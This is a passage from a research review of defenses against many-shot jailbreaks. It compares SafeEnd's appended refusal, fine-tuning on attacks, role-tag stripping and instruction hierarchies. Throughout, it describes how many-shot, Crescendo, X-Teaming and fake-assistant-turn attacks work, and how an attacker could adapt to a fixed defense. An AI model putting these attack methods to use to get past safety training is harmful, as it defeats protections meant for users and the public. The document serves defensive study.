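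## One refusal placed after the user's question

A developer's examples lose much of their effect when the attacker's examples come between them and the question. The company running the model can avoid this by adding its own example after everything the user has sent. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2026 with a single refusal, using a method they call SafeEnd. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the success rate of a many-shot jailbreak from 63.5% to 4.2%. No refusals at the start of a prompt have been nearly as effective against such an attack.

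### Two fixed lines

The defender adds the same example after every user's question. In the example, a user asks, "How can I bypass system security checks?", and the assistant replies, "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines." During an attack, the full prompt contains the attacker's demonstrations, then the question the attacker wants answered, then this example. The defender doesn't have to recognize an attack or have access to the model's weights.

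The lines come from research on a different problem, which is that fine-tuning a chat model on harmful examples, or even on harmless work such as writing database queries, can weaken its refusals. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest amount of extra training that would repair the damage. They used an optimization procedure to pick one exchange out of 256 candidates, then trained the damaged models on it for ten passes. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples answered 95.5% of harmful questions before the repair and none after it. The rate fell from 98.5% to 16.4% on Mistral-7B and from 98.8% to 10.0% on Qwen2.5-7B, both slightly below the original model's rate.

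The procedure selected this exchange for its effect on a model's weights, but SafeEnd only adds it to the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. Chen and colleagues did not try other refusals in the same position, so we don't know whether any refusal would work as well.

### Results on four models

Two of the attacks in the study use harmful demonstrations: the ordinary many-shot jailbreak and the strengthened version from *PANDAS*. The other two are conversations. Crescendo starts with innocent questions and escalates over several turns, while X-Teaming uses a group of AI agents that adjust their approach as the target replies. With two sets of harmful questions, HarmBench and AdvBench, this makes eight combinations for each model. These are the attack success rates on the two open models:

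| Defense | Llama-3.1-8B, many-shot on HarmBench | Llama-3.1-8B, average of all eight | Qwen2.5-7B, many-shot on HarmBench | Qwen2.5-7B, average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 76.7% | 39.5% | 45.2% |
| Ten refusals at the start | 55.0% | 66.5% | 34.0% | 38.6% |
| MTSA (fine-tuning) | 28.0% | 33.3% | 16.5% | 18.8% |
| MUSE (fine-tuning) | 25.0% | 30.3% | 14.5% | 17.0% |
| SafeEnd | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 1.9% |

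Chen and colleagues give SafeEnd's average on Llama as 2.8%, but the eight rates they list average 2.3%. By either figure, one refusal after the question lowered the average by about 74 percentage points, while ten refusals at the start lowered it by 10.

SafeEnd lowered the success rates of the conversational attacks the most, reducing both to 0% on all four models in the main comparison. These included GPT-4o, where Crescendo had succeeded on every AdvBench question. SafeEnd was designed to cancel harmful demonstrations, so it is odd that it worked best on attacks that don't supply any. The last message in such an attack may depend heavily on the conversation just before it, and an unrelated exchange about security checks may disrupt that connection. The judge, a classifier called LlamaGuard-3, checked only whether replies were unsafe, so a reply that no longer followed the conversation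 would count as a success for the defense.

Many-shot attacks are a weak test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro because they succeeded only about 10% of the time with no defense. SafeEnd lowered that to between 4.0% and 4.5%. The rate ended up near 4% on all four models, whether it had started at 10% or 75%. On HarmBench, SafeEnd's two lines lowered the log-odds of a successful attack by 3.7 on Llama but only 0.9 on GPT-4o. A reduction as large as Llama's would have taken GPT-4o to about 0.3%. The refusal may work less well on some models, but it also looks as if a small share of harmful questions get answered despite the refusal.

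### Longer attacks

With SafeEnd, the attack success rate stayed low as attacks grew from 32 to 256 demonstrations, never exceeding about 4.2% on Llama, 3.5% on Qwen, 2.5% on DeepSeek-V3 or 2.1% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

This test is easier than it sounds. Llama's undefended rate peaked at 64 demonstrations, so longer attacks were no stronger against it. The undefended rates on DeepSeek and Gemini Flash reached only 12.1% and 10.7% with 256 demonstrations. Qwen is the most informative case because its undefended rate rose from 22.0% with 32 demonstrations to 39.5% with 256. If SafeEnd subtracted a constant amount from Qwen's log-odds, enough to turn 39.5% into 3.5%, the defended rate would rise from about 1.5% to 3.5% over the same range. A ceiling of 3.5% is equally consistent with that slow rise and with no rise.

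The demonstrations also seem to have been short. The average GPT-4o prompt, including SafeEnd's lines, was 2,649 tokens, a small fraction of the length of the longest attack on Claude 2.0.

These results don't quite agree with the main comparison. Chen and colleagues label that comparison a 32-shot test and report undefended rates of 63.5% for Llama and 39.5% for Qwen. In the test of longer attacks, Llama reaches 63.5% at 64 demonstrations, and Qwen's rates range from 22.0% to 39.5%. The main comparison may use each model's worst result, regardless of length. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, especially for Qwen, but the rates with SafeEnd are low at every length.

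### The comparison with trained defenses

SafeEnd also did much better than two defenses that change the model's weights, but neither was built for many-shot attacks. In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a target model against an attacking model that improved alongside it, in conversations of at most five rounds. In *MUSE*, Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a tree search to find the turns at which a conversation becomes risky, then trained the model to prefer safer replies at those turns. The many-shot figures therefore show how well this training carries over to an unfamiliar attack, but they are not evidence about fine-tuning on harmful demonstrations themselves.

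Crescendo and X-Teaming should have suited the trained defenses better, since both are gradual attacks, but they still succeeded 24.5% to 34.0% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B with MUSE. In Yan and colleagues' own tests of MUSE on the older Llama-3-8B, three gradual attacks succeeded at most 1.5% of the time. The attacks and models differed, but a gap this large suggests that a defense can look far weaker in someone else's experiment than in its designers' own, and so far only SafeEnd's designers have tested SafeEnd.

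### The placement test

The best evidence that position matters comes from moving the same two lines around. Chen and colleagues put them at the start of the prompt, in the middle of the attack, or after the question, and measured attack success on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Position of the refusal | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, HarmBench | Crescendo, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
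| No refusal | 63.5% | 74.8% | 77.0% | 86.2% |
| Start | 58.0% | 69.0% | 71.5% | 80.3% |
| Middle | 42.5% | 51.2% | 55.8% | 63.0% |
| After the question | 4.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On HarmBench, the refusal shifts the log-odds of a successful many-shot attack by 0.23 when placed at the start of the prompt, 0.86 in the middle and 3.7 at the end. The effect at the end is about sixteen times the effect at the start, which none of the rules based on counting good and bad examples would predict.

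The direction of the effect fits Dai and Patel's finding that the demonstrations nearest the question have the most influence. But their demonstrations all came before the question, and here the large jump happens when the refusal moves after it. That move puts the refusal later in the prompt and also places it between the question and the reply. Testing a fourth position, after the attack but before the question, would separate these two changes. It would also be a more conventional place for a demonstration, since the question would still come last. If the refusal worked nearly as well there, its lateness in the prompt would be the main reason for SafeEnd's success.

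### What the attack changes inside the model

SafeEnd came from a theory about many-shot attacks. As a model reads, it computes an activation for each token, which is a long list of numbers representing that token in its context. Chen and colleagues started from the idea that a safety-trained model refuses a harmful question when the activation at the end of the question falls in a region typical of harmful requests.

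To see what an attack does to this, they first found the two directions along which the activations varied most across a mixture of harmful and harmless questions. They then put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations in front of the same harmful question and plotted the activation at the end. With one demonstration, the points lay among the harmful questions. The points moved further away each time the number of demonstrations doubled, and with 16 they were all on the harmless side. This happened in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

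The plots show that the drift accompanies the attack, but not that it causes the harmful replies. Qwen's points were all on the harmless side by 16 demonstrations, yet many-shot attacks with 32 or more demonstrations succeeded at most 39.5% of the time on HarmBench. A question can evidently land among the harmless ones on this plot without getting a harmful answer.

Any long prompt might also move the activations, and the study describes no control with harmless demonstrations or filler. Such a control would be useful because *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) reports that even repeated examples or random dummy text can get past a model's safety training.

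### Is it a temporary kind of fine-tuning?

Chen and colleagues explain the drift as fine-tuning that lasts only as long as the prompt. In ordinary fine-tuning, gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that makes the example replies more likely. They argue that reading N harmful demonstrations moves a question's activation in the same direction as training on those N examples would:

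ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N)·Σ ∇Z(x)·∇Lᵢ

Z(x) is the activation of question x, and ∇Z(x) describes how it responds to changes in the weights. Lᵢ is the negative log-likelihood of the i-th harmful reply, ∇Lᵢ is the change in weights that would raise it fastest, and η is the size of the step. A refusal should then add a step in the opposite direction:

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

On this account, a single refusal can cancel many harmful examples because safety training has gathered all refusals into one small region. The refusal pushes strongly toward that region, while the harmful examples push weakly in scattered directions. *Safety at One Shot* offers some support from training. The changes that restored safety had a few dominant directions, almost opposite to those of harmful training. But Chen and colleagues report no measurement of how strongly a refusal pushes when it is only text in a prompt.

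The first formula was meant to explain why the attack grows stronger with more demonstrations, but it does not easily do so. It divides the sum by N, so if every harmful demonstration pushes the activation equally hard in the same direction, 256 of them move it no further than one does. The formula predicts growth only if η increases with N, and the derivation gives no reason to expect that.

The connection to fine-tuning comes from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. They proved that adding text to a prompt has the same effect on a model's output as leaving the text out and changing some of the weights. A small sum shows the idea. If added text changes a layer's input from 2 to 6, and the layer multiplies its input by 3, the output is 18. You could also get 18 by keeping the input at 2 and multiplying by 9. In a real layer with weight matrix W, where the text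 changes the input from a to a + d, the equivalent change in the weights is

ΔW = W·d·aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because multiplying ΔW by a gives exactly W·d.

This is true of any prompt, and even of an untrained network with random weights, so it can't show that a model is training itself on the examples in its prompt. Dherin and colleagues also rewrite the successive weight changes as steps of gradient descent, but they point out that any series of changes can be written that way.

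Their stronger evidence comes from small models trained on linear regression, where the implied weight changes closely resembled those of real fine-tuning on the same examples. But linear regression is very different from refusing to give bomb instructions, so the result may not carry over. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the mathematics but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

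In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested a language model, LLaMa-7B. Chen and colleagues cite this paper in support of their account, but Shen and colleagues argue against the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent. They gave the model the same eight examples in ten different orders, and its predictions changed far more with the order than they did under fine-tuning. They concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

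The result of SafeEnd's own placement test supports the same objection. Order doesn't change a sum, so adding the influences toward harmful and safe answers does not by itself predict that the refusal would work sixteen times better in one place than in another.

### Later text cannot change the question

A more basic problem is that models such as Llama compute each token's activation only from that token and the ones before it. A refusal placed after the question therefore can't change the question's activation, so ΔZ_safe(x) is zero. Dherin and colleagues' formula likewise implies no change in the weights when text doesn't alter a layer's input.

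SafeEnd therefore can't move the question's activations back into the harmful region, as Chen and colleagues say it does. It can change only what the model computes for the refusal's tokens and then for the reply. They measure drift only up to the end of the question, where the refusal has no influence. A better test would compare the activations just before the reply begins, with and without the refusal.

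The theory would make more sense for a refusal placed before the question, where it could affect the question's activation. In the placement test, however, the refusal worked worst when it came before the question.

### What the model writes after the refusal

The prompt ends with the assistant refusing a request about security checks, and the model then has to write what comes next. Its output could depend on how the developer's software formats the two lines, which Chen and colleagues don't specify.

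If the software leaves the assistant's last message open, the model will carry on from a refusal it seems to have given already. This would stop almost any attack, but it would also turn away ordinary questions, and the over-refusal results make that very unlikely. Here are the shares of harmless requests that the models failed to answer helpfully:

| Defense | Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | Llama-3.1-8B, OKTest | Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | Qwen2.5-7B, OKTest |
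|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 8.0% | 19.3% | 1.6% |
| SafeEnd | 9.2% | 8.4% | 19.7% | 3.2% |
| MUSE | 28.0% | 17.0% | 25.6% | 11.6% |

SafeEnd's largest effect on over-refusal was to double Qwen's rate on OKTest, which had been very low. The written reminder in the *SoK* survey caused far more over-refusal on Llama.

The software could instead close the refusal and start a new assistant message. The conversation would then contain a question that was just refused and, before it, the user's question, still unanswered. Or it could paste both lines into the user's message, below the question. The model might then treat them as part of what the user typed, which would make SafeEnd more like the closing line of Anil and colleagues' warning than like a demonstration.

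Position can have different effects in these two arrangements, as Laddha and colleagues found with conflicting instructions. Anyone reproducing SafeEnd would need to know which arrangement the study used.

The models go back and answer harmless questions in every format. Llama solved 77.8% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K with SafeEnd and 78.1% without it. Across seven tests of general ability and long-document reading, its average score fell from 33.9 to 33.6 with SafeEnd, compared with 32.1 for MUSE and 31.3 for MTSA. The changes on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as small.

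The Llama baseline, however, may belong to an older model. The undefended scores for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the science test GPQA and MT-Bench are identical, after rounding, to those that Yan and colleagues published for Llama-3-8B, and it would be surprising for two different models to match on all three. If the baseline does come from the older model, differences of a few tenths of a point on Llama can't show whether SafeEnd had any effect. The two papers also report different results for MUSE, which lowered the GSM8K score by 2.3 points in Chen and colleagues' test and raised it by 0.3 in its designers' own.

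The results on harmless questions rule out the simplest explanation of SafeEnd, that the model copies the nearest reply, because it would then refuse mathematics problems too. It seems more likely that the added refusal leads the model to refuse only when it has detected something harmful in the question. If so, the model's activations must still contain that information after the attack, even when the question appears among the harmless ones in the two-dimensional plot.

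Two more conditions would help test this. The first would replace the refusal with an ordinary exchange, such as a question about a capital city and its answer. If that also stopped most attacks, the interruption would matter more than the refusal. The second would put a harmless question at the end of a many-shot attack. The study seems to have tested harmless questions only in prompts without an attack, so its results don't show whether SafeEnd makes the model respond to the question or just to the harmful text around it.

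### Replication and attackers who know the defense

No one seems to have published an independent replication of SafeEnd. One would be useful, partly because some of the comparison results are strangely regular. Ten refusals at the start of the prompt reduced the attack success rate on Llama by 12.5% to 14.3% of its original value in all eight combinations, although the attacks work in very different ways. Wei and colleagues' results varied much more, with the same two refusals nearly stopping one transferred attack and only slightly weakening another.

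Chen and colleagues describe no attack designed around SafeEnd, and none of the attackers in the study appears to have known about it. X-Teaming adapts to a model's replies, but the study leaves more adaptive attackers to future work. The two lines are public and never change, so an attacker can add them to an open model's input while developing a prompt.

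## Fine-tuning the model to resist harmful examples

Refusals and warnings in the prompt don't change the model's underlying tendency to copy whatever the examples show. Fine-tuning is meant to weaken that tendency by training the model on many-shot attacks that end in a good reply. Anil and colleagues found that this only forced the attacker to use more demonstrations. But after Ackerman and Panickssery trained a small open model on a different mix of attacks, adding demonstrations barely helped the attacker.

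### Training that only delayed the attack

Anil and colleagues first studied ordinary safety training, which consists of supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, a method that scores the model's own replies. They measured many-shot attacks at several points in both stages. The intercept rose during training, so a harmful reply became less likely when the prompt contained no demonstrations. The slope did not fall, so each added demonstration still helped the attacker as much as before.

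They then trained the model on the attack itself. Each training prompt held 1 to 10 demonstrations and a final question. The requests in the demonstrations were harmless or harmful, the replies were good or bad, and the final question was harmless or harmful, which makes eight combinations. They trained the model to give a good final reply in all eight. Test prompts held up to 30 demonstrations. The intercept again rose, and the slope hardly changed.

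Reinforcement learning gave the same result on a smaller version of Claude 2.0. The researchers replaced the prompts that normally teach harmlessness with attacks of up to 10 demonstrations. The attacks could work at first, so the model would write harmful replies and get low scores for them. Raising the share of attacks to as much as half of all training prompts made no visible difference.

This kind of training can also change how certain a model is of its wording, which might move the intercept without making the model safer. Correcting for this lowered the intercept only slightly, so most of the rise was probably real.

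In the worked example with C = 8 and α = 0.5, the attacker needs 64 demonstrations to give the harmful word a 37% chance. A million-token window holds about 2,900 demonstrations of the length used on Claude 2.0. Training would have to raise the intercept C to about 54 before the attacker needed more than that to reach 37%, because 54² is roughly 2,900. The chance of the harmful word after one demonstration would then be about 1 in 10²³. For a ten-million-token window, C would have to be about 170.

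Even if a higher intercept were enough for today's context windows, the developer would have to retrain whenever the window grew.

The test stopped at 30 demonstrations, so it doesn't directly show what happens at 300. The prediction that long attacks will still succeed assumes that the line stays straight beyond 30. This is reasonable because attacks on the finished Claude 2.0 kept getting stronger up to 205 demonstrations, but that model hadn't received the targeted training.

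### Good examples after training

The experiment is also relevant to whether a developer should combine training with safe demonstrations. Some test prompts contained only harmful requests with good replies, much like Wei and colleagues' in-context defense. After enough supervised training, adding more of these examples no longer made a good reply to the next harmful request more likely (the slope had fallen to about zero), while adding harmful examples still made harmful replies more likely.

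At face value, this counts against combining the two defenses, because training seems to remove the benefit of the developer's examples without reducing the effect of the attacker's. It might also help explain why 20 refusals did so little to protect Claude 2.0, which had already had safety training.

However, a flat slope could just mean that good replies were already almost certain. Suppose that training has cut the starting chance of harm to 0.01%. Under simple counting with Δ = 1, one refusal lowers it to about 0.004%. The negative log-likelihood of refusing then falls from 0.0001 to 0.00004, a change too small to see on a plot. That refusal would still cancel one harmful demonstration added by the attacker.

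Wording also affects the measure, which is the probability of one exact reply. Examples change that probability partly by showing the model how replies in that collection are usually phrased. Training on similar replies teaches the same phrasing, so the slope could flatten even if the examples' effect on safety had not changed.

A worse possibility for the developer is that the model learned to disregard good examples. In training, the right reply was good whatever the demonstrations showed, so the model could have learned to ignore all demonstrations. But it did not ignore the harmful ones.

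Telling these possibilities apart would require giving the trained model safe and harmful demonstrations in the same prompt. Anil and colleagues tested them in separate prompts, as did Ackerman and Panickssery. When Ackerman and Panickssery tested long conversations in which the assistant had refused one harmful request after another, both the original and the fine-tuned model replied appropriately at least 98% of the time, so training had little room to improve the results.

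Demonstrations chosen before a round of training may not work the same way after it. For example, benign demonstrations helped attackers before OLMo's preference training but not after it.

### Training that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B in a single pass through about 4,000 examples. Some of these examples were attacks, which showed an assistant either answering harmful questions or insulting people who had asked innocent ones. The attacks were much longer than those in the earlier study, ranging from 8 demonstrations to 49 for harmful questions and 65 for insults.

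In half of the attacks, the invented conversation used the model's real role tags, the markers that separate user turns from assistant turns. In the other half, the whole conversation was inside one user message, with imitation tags chosen at random. Every attack ended with a reply that broke the pattern, and the model learned only from that reply. The remaining examples were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve in-context learning.

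The researchers tested the model on new examples from the two kinds of attack used in training and on two collections of harmful questions that it had not seen. These are the shares of replies that one judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, considered appropriate after 48 demonstrations (28 for the last collection of harmful questions):

| Attack | Original model, real tags | Fine-tuned, real tags | Original model, imitation tags | Fine-tuned, imitation tags |
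|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults (in training) | 4% | 100% | 27% | 99% |
| Harmful questions (in training) | 56% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, new collection | 71% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, another new collection | 79% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

Scores from a second judge, GPT-4 Turbo, were within three points of the first judge's except on insults with imitation tags, where GPT-4 Turbo rated 46% of the original model's replies appropriate.

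Fine-tuning also changed the slopes. With real tags, the fine-tuned model's slope was close to zero for insults and for one new collection. For the other new collection it was slightly positive, so harmful replies became less likely as the attack grew. The model may have learned to treat a long run of harmful answers as a sign of an attack. Oddly, the harmful questions used in training were the only set where longer attacks still made harmful replies more likely.

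The fine-tuned model does not seem to have lost its ability to learn from examples. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this by showing the model strings of ones and zeros rewritten as "odds" and "evens" and having it work out the rule without instructions. The fine-tuned and original models did equally well with up to 64 examples, but this is only one task, and it is similar to the number puzzles used in training. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests than the original. Its MT-Bench score was 7.73, compared with 7.85 for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

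In long, friendly conversations, the fine-tuned model's style changed, with less explanation and fewer lists. When Claude compared the two models' replies to everyday questions side by side, it rated the original's better 52% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 23%. Judged one at a time, the replies were about equally appropriate. But the fine-tuned model's refusals often did better in side-by-side comparisons because they addressed the particular request. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that more varied ordinary conversations in the training data would reduce the change in style.

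They also tried training the model to predict some of the fake assistant's harmful replies as well as the good reply at the end, hoping this would help the model distinguish the fake assistant from itself. This flattened the slopes very effectively, and the model's own replies looked fine, but they rejected the method because they thought the risk of teaching the model the harmful behavior was too great.

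### Stripping the role tags

A company that hosts a model can delete any real role tags that a user types into a message, so the attacker has to mark the turns of the invented conversation in some other way, such as with imitation tags. The table's columns for imitation tags show that, even without fine-tuning, Llama stopped answering nearly all of the harmful questions, although the insults often still worked.

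On Claude 2.0, changing the labels had not reduced the slope and, if anything, had helped the attacker. Ackerman and Panickssery think the results differ partly because Llama-3.1-8B is too weak to make sense of unfamiliar tags. If so, stripping tags would protect small models best and would help less as models improved.

Anil and colleagues have some evidence that more capable models can adapt. They identified the direction in a model's activations that separates user tags from assistant tags. Then they replaced the tags in ordinary conversations with unrelated words, such as "banana" for the user and "orange" for the assistant. Within the first few exchanges, the activations for "banana" came to resemble those for the user tag, and the activations for "orange" those for the assistant tag. This happened even when the conversation opened with an assistant turn, which initially reversed the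 match.

Stripping tags also can't stop someone who writes fake assistant turns through an API. Those turns arrive with real labels, and the company can't remove them without breaking ordinary conversations.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery credit the imitation tags in their training data, and say that a model fine-tuned without them doesn't generalize beyond its training set. This is plausible, because a model that sees the same attack under many different labels can't rely on the labels to recognize it. If they're right, the training would also resemble instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches a model to give less authority to text from users. But the paper includes no results for a model trained without imitation tags, so the explanation is untested.

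Attack length is another possible explanation. Anil and colleagues trained on at most 10 demonstrations and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65 and tested on 48, so their test attacks were no longer than the longest ones in training. If length were the whole explanation, though, Anil and colleagues' slope should have flattened up to 10 demonstrations and steepened after that, and they report no such change.

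The models were also very different. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to learn faster from harmful examples, so a method that works on a model with 8 billion parameters could fail on a bigger one. To find the cause, researchers could train four copies of one model, each on either short or long attacks, with or without imitation tags, and test all four on attacks much longer than any used in training.

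Longer tests matter because Ackerman and Panickssery's figures suggest that their defense could fail. If the remaining slope held for the harmful questions used in training, jailbreaks of the fine-tuned model would begin at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They say this is about four times the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. But Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, give the window of Llama-3.1-8B as 128,000 tokens, and Chen and colleagues have attacked the same model with 256 demonstrations. The projected failure would therefore fit well within the model's window.

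The projection is also very uncertain because it assumes that jailbreaks begin when the negative log-likelihood falls to about 1.0 per token. With imitation tags, the original model was already slightly below that level at 48 demonstrations, yet 99% of its replies were still appropriate. If jailbreaks begin only below the original model's level, the same slope puts the failure beyond 10,000 demonstrations, too many to fit in the context window. Ackerman and Panickssery add that a developer could train on longer attacks if the slope turned out to be a problem.

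So the training worked on one small model against attacks of up to 48 demonstrations, which shows that a flatter slope doesn't have to harm ordinary in-context learning. Including many-shot attacks in the training does seem to matter. Many-shot attacks still succeeded at least a quarter of the time on Llama-3.1-8B after training with MTSA or MUSE, which use gradual conversational attacks.

### Can examples replace safety training?

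In 2023, it looked possible that a few demonstrations could make a base model behave well, so developers might not need to fine-tune it. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander et al., 2023) compared chat models with the base models they came from, one token at a time. On average, 77.7% of a chat model's tokens were also the base model's top-ranked token, and 92.2% were among its top three. The tokens that differed were mostly stylistic, such as greetings and transitions, along with words used in refusals and safety warnings.

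Lin and colleagues concluded that training mainly teaches a style of speaking, which examples might also teach. Their method, URIAL, gives a base model a general description of a good assistant and three carefully written exchanges, 1,011 tokens in all. In one exchange, a user asks how to torture a friend who stole money. The assistant comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests better ways to respond.

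ChatGPT then rated the safety of the replies to 200 harmful or provocative requests on a scale of 1 to 5:

| Model | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, no examples | 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7B, three URIAL examples | 4.29 |
| Llama-2-7B, eight URIAL examples | 4.97 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, trained by its developer | 5.00 |

Only one of the five extra examples was specifically about safety. The other four covered mathematics, coding, poetry and a procedure. Scores for helpfulness, clarity and other qualities fell slightly with eight examples, so Lin and colleagues recommended three.

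Eight examples in the prompt nearly matched full safety training on this test, but the test contained plain requests and no many-shot attacks. Without safety training, only the examples in the prompt keep the model refusing, and an attacker can outnumber them with harmful ones.

Zhao and colleagues then tried adding many more good examples. They measured how well base models answered questions in general and didn't test safety. On Llama-3.1-8B, URIAL's average MT-Bench score was 6.13, compared with 8.00 for the version its developer had trained. Adding high-quality examples raised the score for the first turn of a conversation, but the gains stopped at about 10 to 30 examples, and scores trended slightly downward beyond 100.

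Second-turn scores fell as the number of examples grew, eventually dropping below those of the base model with no examples. The examples were all single exchanges, and the model apparently copied that format too closely to handle a follow-up question. Using two-turn examples mostly fixed this on Llama, raising the second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the same examples. Chen and colleagues describe a many-shot attack as something like temporary fine-tuning, and with few examples, prompting and fine-tuning did have similar effects on first-turn scores. On Mistral-7B they were almost equal up to 50 examples. On Llama, putting 3 to 30 examples in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on them, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to catch up. But fine-tuning kept improving with more examples, and its benefits carried over to second turns even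 though the examples were the same single exchanges.

The early plateau is discouraging for developers facing a many-shot attack. Good examples stopped improving the model's answers after 10 to 30, while harmful examples kept making Claude 2.0 less safe past 200. These are different measurements on different models, so they don't prove that refusals would plateau as early, but they are consistent with the small gains from extra refusals on Vicuna and Llama.

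More recent work suggests that distance is another reason to favor training. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, compared written safety instructions with adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the rest of the model unchanged. They trained one adapter on about 18,000 synthetic documents based on the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude. Most of these documents showed an AI handling ethically difficult situations well. They trained a second adapter on similar documents about careful work with no ethical content, then subtracted its effect from the first adapter's. The training included no harmful requests or jailbreaks.

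On Qwen3.5-4B, the written instructions and the adapters protected about equally well against short jailbreaks. Lowet and Kurzeja then put passages from old books between the instructions and the jailbreak. As this padding grew, the instructions lost their effect, and the model eventually did worse with them than without. The adapters kept working, presumably because they act on every token and don't depend on text at the start of the prompt. The padding was harmless, so this doesn't show how well adapters would protect against hundreds of harmful demonstrations, which add length and also give the model a pattern to copy.

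The adapters also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points and made the model somewhat worse at coding and using tools. Effects on three other model families were generally similar but smaller and less consistent.

Lowet and Kurzeja first trained on refused harmful requests and successful jailbreaks, and found that this training generalized poorly to new jailbreaks. That is a reason to be cautious about training only on many-shot attacks, since attackers can switch to another method.

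### Many-shot attacks on current models

Public tests of recent commercial models don't settle whether training has fixed the problem, mainly because companies now put other defenses around the model. He and Li (2026) write in *For Research Purpose Only* that many fixed-prompt attacks, among which they include many-shot jailbreaks, no longer work on the most advanced models. This remark is about the group as a whole, so it doesn't show how well any one model resists a long run of harmful demonstrations.

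*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, ran on four flagship products in July 2026. FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of 67 attack techniques and 500 combinations chosen by experts. One of the techniques plants invented turns in which the assistant has already complied. The researchers looked for jailbreaks that worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They found 448 for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

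These results differ widely between companies, but Timm and colleagues don't report a separate success rate for long runs of invented turns. They also recommend screening a model's inputs, reasoning and outputs, because one layer of protection can catch what another misses. Such screening is sensible for a product, but outsiders then can't easily tell how much the model's own training contributes. Harmful demonstrations still worked on GPT-5.4 in Zhang, Mistry and colleagues' tests, so we shouldn't assume that training alone now stops the attack.

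The effect of training is easier to see in open models because researchers can run them without a company's filters. Of the four that Dai and Patel tested, only GPT-OSS-20B resisted the attack. Something in OpenAI's training may explain this, but the tests don't show what. Fine-tuning also builds the protection into an open model's weights, so it doesn't depend on whoever runs the model adding a refusal or a filter. But anyone who has the weights can train the protection away.

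## Training the model to rank its sources of instruction

Fine-tuning on many-shot attacks teaches a model to resist one kind of prompt. A more general approach is to train it to weigh each part of the prompt by its source. In an instruction hierarchy, the developer's text outranks the user's, which outranks tool output. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked source. The effect of safe demonstrations depends on their number, position and strength relative to the attacker's examples, whereas a hierarchy is meant to reduce the influence of the attacker's text, however long it is.

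### The 2024 proposal

The idea comes from OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. The paper proposed ranking system messages first, then user messages, then the model's earlier outputs, and tool outputs last.

A model that ignored all low-ranked text would be useless, because it would ignore users' requests. So the training examples had to show when a low-ranked instruction is acceptable. The researchers split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts and placed them at different ranks. For example, the system message might ask for a poem, and the user might ask for it to be in Spanish. The model learned to give the reply it would have given if the whole request had been in the system message.

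When instructions conflicted, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, which the researchers called context ignorance. If the system message forbids legal advice and the user tries to trick the model into giving it, the correct reply still contains none. When the model could not sensibly continue this way, it learned to refuse.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a copy trained the same way but without them. Protection against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks.

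The jailbreak result is hard to interpret because the tests put the jailbreak in the system message. This gave the attack the highest rank, so following the ranking would not lead the model to reject it. Training may instead have made the model more cautious in general. The over-refusal tests fit that explanation, because the model became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks and innocent questions about its system message. On the other over-refusal tests, it did nearly as well as the comparison model.

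### Newer training data

OpenAI now ranks some safety rules above instructions from developers and users, so when a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should follow the safety rule. The harmful question at the end of a many-shot attack therefore conflicts with a higher-ranked rule even if the developer has written nothing about safety.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the hierarchy as a process of elimination. The model starts with the set of all possible replies, B₀, and works down the ranks. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that the i-th source allows, then

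Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, unless that leaves nothing, in which case Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

A user can narrow the set of replies that the developer allows but can't widen it.

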